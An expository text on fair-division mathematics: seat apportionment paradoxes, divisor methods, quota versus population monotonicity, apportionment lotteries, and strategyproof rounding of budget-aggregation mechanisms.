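In fair division, population monotonicity concerns the arrival of new claimants. In apportionment, it means that a growing state must not lose a seat to a shrinking one. Gölz and colleagues define it by comparing any two lists of populations, p and p′, and any two house sizes, h and h′. A method is population monotone if there are never two states i and j such that

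- p′_i ≥ p_i and p′_j ≤ p_j, and
- i has fewer seats at (p′, h′) than at (p, h), while j has more.

This definition also rules out the Alabama paradox. If a state lost a seat when the house grew and populations stayed the same, another state would have to gain one, although neither population had changed. The Virginia and Maine case does not violate the definition, because both states grew, but it does violate a stricter version that forbids a transfer of seats from i to j whenever i has grown by at least as large a percentage as j.

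Another definition that might seem more natural, and the closest to preference-monotonicity, is that a state must not lose a seat when its population rises and no other population changes. Hamilton's method satisfies this in a house of fixed size. The growing state's exact share rises and every other state's share falls, so by the argument about surpluses no other state can take a seat from it. Balinski and Young (1980), in *The Theory of Apportionment*, reject this definition as too weak to be useful, because in practice all populations change at once.

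The other definition, that a state must not lose a seat when its exact share rises, is too strong. Suppose three equal states compete for one seat. A method that treats states alike must allow any of them to win it. Under this definition, any state whose exact share rises above one third must therefore have the seat, but two states can be above one third at the same time. Balinski and Young prove that, with three or more states, no reasonable method meets this condition, except possibly when the number of seats equals the number of states.

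### One divisor for everybody

Divisor methods avoid all three paradoxes. They start with a divisor x, roughly the number of residents per seat. We divide each state's population by x and round the result by a fixed rule. If this hands out too many seats, we raise x, and if it hands out too few, we lower it.

Each method has its own threshold for rounding up a quotient between k and k + 1. The table applies four of these methods to Young's three states.

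| Method | Threshold for rounding up | 21 seats (A, B, C) | 22 seats (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | k | 14, 3, 4 | 14, 3, 5 |
| Hill | √(k(k + 1)) | 14, 3, 4 | 15, 3, 4 |
| Webster | k + ½ | 15, 2, 4 | 15, 2, 5 |
| Jefferson | k + 1 | 15, 2, 4 | 16, 2, 4 |

The United States has used Hill's method since 1941. Many countries divide seats among parties by Jefferson's or Webster's method, under the names D'Hondt and Sainte-Laguë.

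When the house grows, the divisor falls, so every quotient rises and no state loses a seat. Now suppose populations change and state i loses a seat although it has not shrunk. The divisor must have risen, so any state j that has not grown has a lower quotient and cannot gain a seat. When a new state joins, the divisor may rise or fall, but the quotients of all the old states move in the same direction, so no seat passes from one old state to another.

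Balinski and Young also prove the converse for the stricter version of population monotonicity. Any method that satisfies this version must be a divisor method, provided it treats states alike, depends only on the proportions between populations and meets two further mild conditions.

### Why no method avoids every problem

Jefferson's method gives state A 16 of the 22 seats, although A's exact share is 14.92. Hamilton's method cannot do this because it always gives a state its exact share rounded either down or up, a property called satisfying quota. Balinski and Young proved that no method can both satisfy quota and be population monotone when there are at least four states and enough seats.

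Their proof assumes that the method treats all states alike. Gölz and colleagues found a short proof for five states that does not need this assumption. It compares three lists of populations, each with 10 seats to divide.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting populations | 824 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| State 5 grows | 824 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 222 |
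| States 2 and 3 shrink | 824 | 44 → 1 | 44 → 1 | 44 | 44 |

At the start, state 1's exact share is 8.24, so it gets 8 or 9 seats.

1. If it gets 9, one small state gets the last seat. Call it state 5, and let it grow to 222. State 1's exact share is now 6.99 and state 5's is 1.88, so together they get at most 9 seats. One of states 2, 3 and 4 must therefore gain a seat while state 1 loses at least two, although neither population has changed.
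2. If it gets 8, two small states get one seat each. Call them states 4 and 5, and let states 2 and 3 shrink to 1 resident each. State 1's exact share is now 9.02, so it gets at least 9 seats and at most one is left. State 4 or state 5 loses its seat while state 1 gains one, and again neither population has changed.

*Quota and population monotonicity across house sizes are incompatible for apportionment* (Varshney, 2026) extends this result to four states, if the two houses being compared can differ in size. With three states, Webster's method satisfies both conditions.

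### Which property to give up

The case for keeping quota is that it is easy to check and ensures that no state loses a whole seat to rounding. A method that violates quota can also consistently favour states of one size. Over the five apportionments from 1791 to 1830, Jefferson's method gave New York 128 seats, when its exact shares added up to 123.6. Delaware got 6 instead of 8.5.

But only some divisor methods have such a bias. Young calculates that over the 22 censuses from 1791 to 2000, Hill's method would have given small states about 3.6% more seats than their exact shares. Under Webster's method, the difference would have been less than 0.1%.

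Webster's method can violate quota too, though Balinski and Young consider this extremely unlikely in practice. Suppose a state of 700 people and five small states of 61, 61, 60, 60 and 58 divide 10 seats. The large state's proportional share is exactly 7 seats, but Webster's method gives it 6 and gives the four largest of the small states one each. Giving the large state a seventh seat would leave one of those four with none. Balinski and Young use this kind of comparison to argue against quota, which measures errors in seats, because one seat is a small part of a large state's representation but may be all of a small state's. *The Census and the Second Law* also finds the arguments for quota unpersuasive. One objection is that the small states have 30% of the people but get 40% of the seats.

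A method that gives up population monotonicity can still avoid the Alabama paradox. Balinski and Young's Quota method satisfies quota and never takes a seat away when the house grows. It hands out seats one at a time, each to the state with the largest p_i/(a_i + 1), where a_i is the number of seats state i already has. It skips any state that would then have more than its exact share, rounded up, of the seats handed out so far. But in one of their examples, with four states and 13 seats, a state loses a seat when its population rises and the others' populations stay the same, which never happens under Hamilton's method.

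Gölz and colleagues also give a strategic reason for population monotonicity. If a population correction can make a state lose a seat, states may hold back part of their count until they know whether revealing it would help. Under a population monotone method, reporting the full count at once is the best strategy, even for groups of states.

For a parliament that divides its seats again after each census, Webster's method seems the best choice. It rarely violates quota, whereas Hamilton's method produced several paradoxes within a few decades. Hamilton's method is simpler, though, and its paradoxes matter less in a one-off division, where there is no earlier result to compare.

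Another option is a lottery that gives each state its exact share of seats on average, which Geoffrey Grimmett proposed in 2004. We put the states in random order and lay their exact shares end to end on a number line, starting from a random point between 0 and 1. Each state gets one seat for every whole number in its segment. New York lost its 27th seat in 2020 but would have kept it with 89 more residents. Under the lottery, those residents would have raised its expected number of seats by only 0.0001.

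Grimmett's lottery satisfies quota, but it can produce an allocation that no method could extend to a larger house without violating quota or taking a seat from some state. Gölz and colleagues construct a lottery that avoids this problem. They cannot do the same for population monotonicity, because their lottery picks a method at random, and no method satisfies both quota and population monotonicity. A weaker requirement is that a coalition of parties be no less likely to reach any given number of seats when its members gain votes. *Sampford Apportionment Satisfies Threshold Monotonicity* (2026) proves that a lottery can combine this property with quota and exact shares on average.

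### Budgets in whole units

Rounding hardly matters when a budget is counted in cents, but it does when the budget is counted in jobs or hours. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke, 2025) studies rules for combining voters' proposals on how to divide a budget into whole units, such as hiring slots to be shared among university departments. The simplest approach is to apply a rule for divisible budgets and round the result.

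If we average the proposals and round by Hamilton's method, the rule stays score-monotonic. When a voter moves units to a project from others, only that project's average rises, so by the argument about surpluses it cannot lose a unit to another. This doesn't hold if we replace the average with independent markets, the best-known moving-phantom mechanism. Suppose thirteen voters divide three hiring slots among departments a, b and c. Eleven want all three for b, one wants all three for a, and the last proposes (2, 0, 1). Independent markets gives the departments about 0.43, 2.36 and 0.21 slots, which round to (1, 2, 0). If the last voter moves the slot for c to a, the shares become about 0.46, 2.54 and 0, which round to (0, 3, 0), so a loses its only slot after gaining support.

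| Last voter's proposal | Independent markets (a, b, c) | After Hamilton's method |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | 0.43, 2.36, 0.21 | 1, 2, 0 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.46, 2.54, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |

Department a loses its only slot because a voter proposed more for it. When she stops supporting c, the mechanism divides c's 0.21 between a and b in proportion to what they already have. Department b gets most of it, and its fractional part overtakes a's. Webster's method would give b all three slots in both cases.

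The example also shows that the rounded rule is not strategyproof, since a voter who wants all three slots for a does better by proposing one slot for c. Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues prove that the independent markets rule is no longer strategyproof when we round its results by Hamilton's method or the Quota method. The same is true of Webster's and Jefferson's methods, at least if ties go to the project with the larger amount.

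One remedy is to build the rounding into the mechanism itself. Each project has its own phantom votes, which start at zero, and at each step at most one phantom on one project moves up by one unit. The sum of the medians then rises by at most one unit at a time, so it cannot skip over the budget. Every such mechanism is strategyproof. Each is also score-monotonic, because the earlier proof for moving-phantom mechanisms requires only that phantoms never move down. One such mechanism is the utilitarian rule rounded by Hamilton's method with a fixed tie-breaking order, so rounding afterwards does not always destroy strategyproofness.

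These mechanisms cannot treat all projects alike. If two voters each want the only unit for a different project, the mechanism has to favour one of the projects. But some of them are proportional up to rounding, including FloorIM, a version of independent markets.

Stronger guarantees conflict with strategyproofness. One such guarantee is that if a group is large enough to control one unit and its members all propose money for the same project, at least one member gets some money for a project she proposed to fund. With three voters and three units, this requires only that every voter gets some money for a project she proposed to fund. Yet a computer search found that, with four projects, no strategyproof rule that treats voters alike can guarantee even this. The proof uses 45 profiles.

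A related impossibility result has a short proof. It drops equal treatment of voters and instead assumes that no project gets more than the highest proposal for it or less than the lowest. It also assumes a stronger guarantee, under which larger groups can claim more units. Suppose the proposals are (1, 2, 0, 0), (1, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 2).

1. The first project must get exactly 1 unit, which leaves two units for the other three projects. One of those gets nothing. Suppose it is the second project, so voter 1 gets only one unit that she proposed.
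2. If voter 1 proposes (0, 3, 0, 0) instead, the guarantee entitles her to at least one unit for the second project.
3. The first project must still get a unit. Without it, either voter 2 or voter 3 would get nothing she wanted, or both would get only one unit each, although together they can claim two for one of them.
4. Voter 1 now gets at least two units that she truly wanted, so the lie pays.

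The conflict is sharper if voters can propose fractions, such as 2.5 hours, but the result must be in whole units. With at least three possible outcomes, every strategyproof rule that can return any whole-number division is a dictatorship, in which one voter always gets the division closest to her ideal. Organisers can avoid a dictatorship by rounding each proposal to the nearest whole-number division and applying one of the phantom mechanisms. A voter can still gain by lying, but with m projects a lie brings the result closer to her ideal by at most m units of total distance, which is a small gain when a budget of thousands of units is divided among a handful of projects.
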